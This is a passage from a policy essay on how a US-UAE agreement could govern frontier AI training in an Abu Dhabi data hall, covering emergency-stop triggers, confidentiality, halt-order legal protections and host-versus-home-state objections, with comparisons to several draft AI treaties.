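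Both governments would have to be able to read the criterion for triggering an emergency stop. The American voluntary scheme uses a classified threshold, and the UAE could hardly promise to halt a run based on one it was not allowed to know. An unclassified description of the worrying result would be enough to trigger the stop, even if American specialists used classified tests afterwards.

Confidentiality terms would limit which officials saw the results and forbid those officials to work on competing models. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of the hall, a rule also found in the MIRI draft. Neither government could pass the information to a third country without the other's permission. A barrier between the Emirati inspectors and G42 would be the hardest term to make credible, given Sheikh Tahnoon's two roles.

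A company that obeyed a valid halt order would need protection. Both governments would promise not to punish the company or order it to disobey, and their courts would reject customers' claims for the lost computing time. The agreement between the United States and Britain under the CLOUD Act, in force since October 2022, is a partial precedent. Each country removed legal barriers so that communications companies could answer certain data orders from the other country. If the halt turned out to be unreasonable, the government that ordered it could compensate the developer.

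The agreement would not by itself give an American agency power over the developer. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation is not automatically enforceable in American courts. Congress would have to pass a law authorising halt orders, or the developer would have to accept them in its contract for the cluster.

### Why a host might refuse to defer

The UAE could object that it would be trusting a foreign government to judge a danger inside the UAE's borders. If the US government protected its company and disaster followed, the UAE could not easily excuse itself by saying it had left the matter to the US, because a host country has its own duty of due diligence.

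The best reply is that the UAE would defer to the Americans only on who leads the tests. It would keep the power to stop the machines and to refuse a restart, and it could take over the assessment if the Americans missed a deadline. It would also gain information it cannot get now, including test results and the run's history.

A broader treaty also raises an objection about who writes the rules. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council. They could invite other countries to join its discussions, but not to vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can change the rules faster. That argument will not persuade a host that supplies the land, the power and much of the money. Trager and colleagues would put countries with and without advanced AI industries on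 the board. Such a board might change the rules more slowly, but it would be easier for the UAE to accept.

### Why a home state might keep its secrets

The United States could object that inspections would reveal how its best models work. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have learned technological secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. To limit this risk, they propose that each government supervise its own companies, so that the international organisation deals mainly with governments.

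That answer works for the developer's offices in San Francisco but not for the hall in Abu Dhabi, where the host already has physical access to the machines. There, the split key and supervised tests would give the developer more protection than it has today.

Versions of the MIRI draft differ on secrecy. The 2025 text says that parties will not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but it also has the technical body pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. These two provisions could conflict if the technical body held a checkpoint of the San Francisco developer's model. Article IV of another version, in *If Anyone Builds It*, instead has the international agency keep information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation.

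Even the test results would give the UAE's own laboratories a rough idea of what scale to aim for, if they showed that a certain ability had appeared after 10^26 FLOP. The agreement could reduce this risk by giving Emirati officials only a pass or fail for each test instead of exact scores, but that would make the American finding harder for them to check. The raw results could go to the outside assessor, whose judgement both governments would have to trust.
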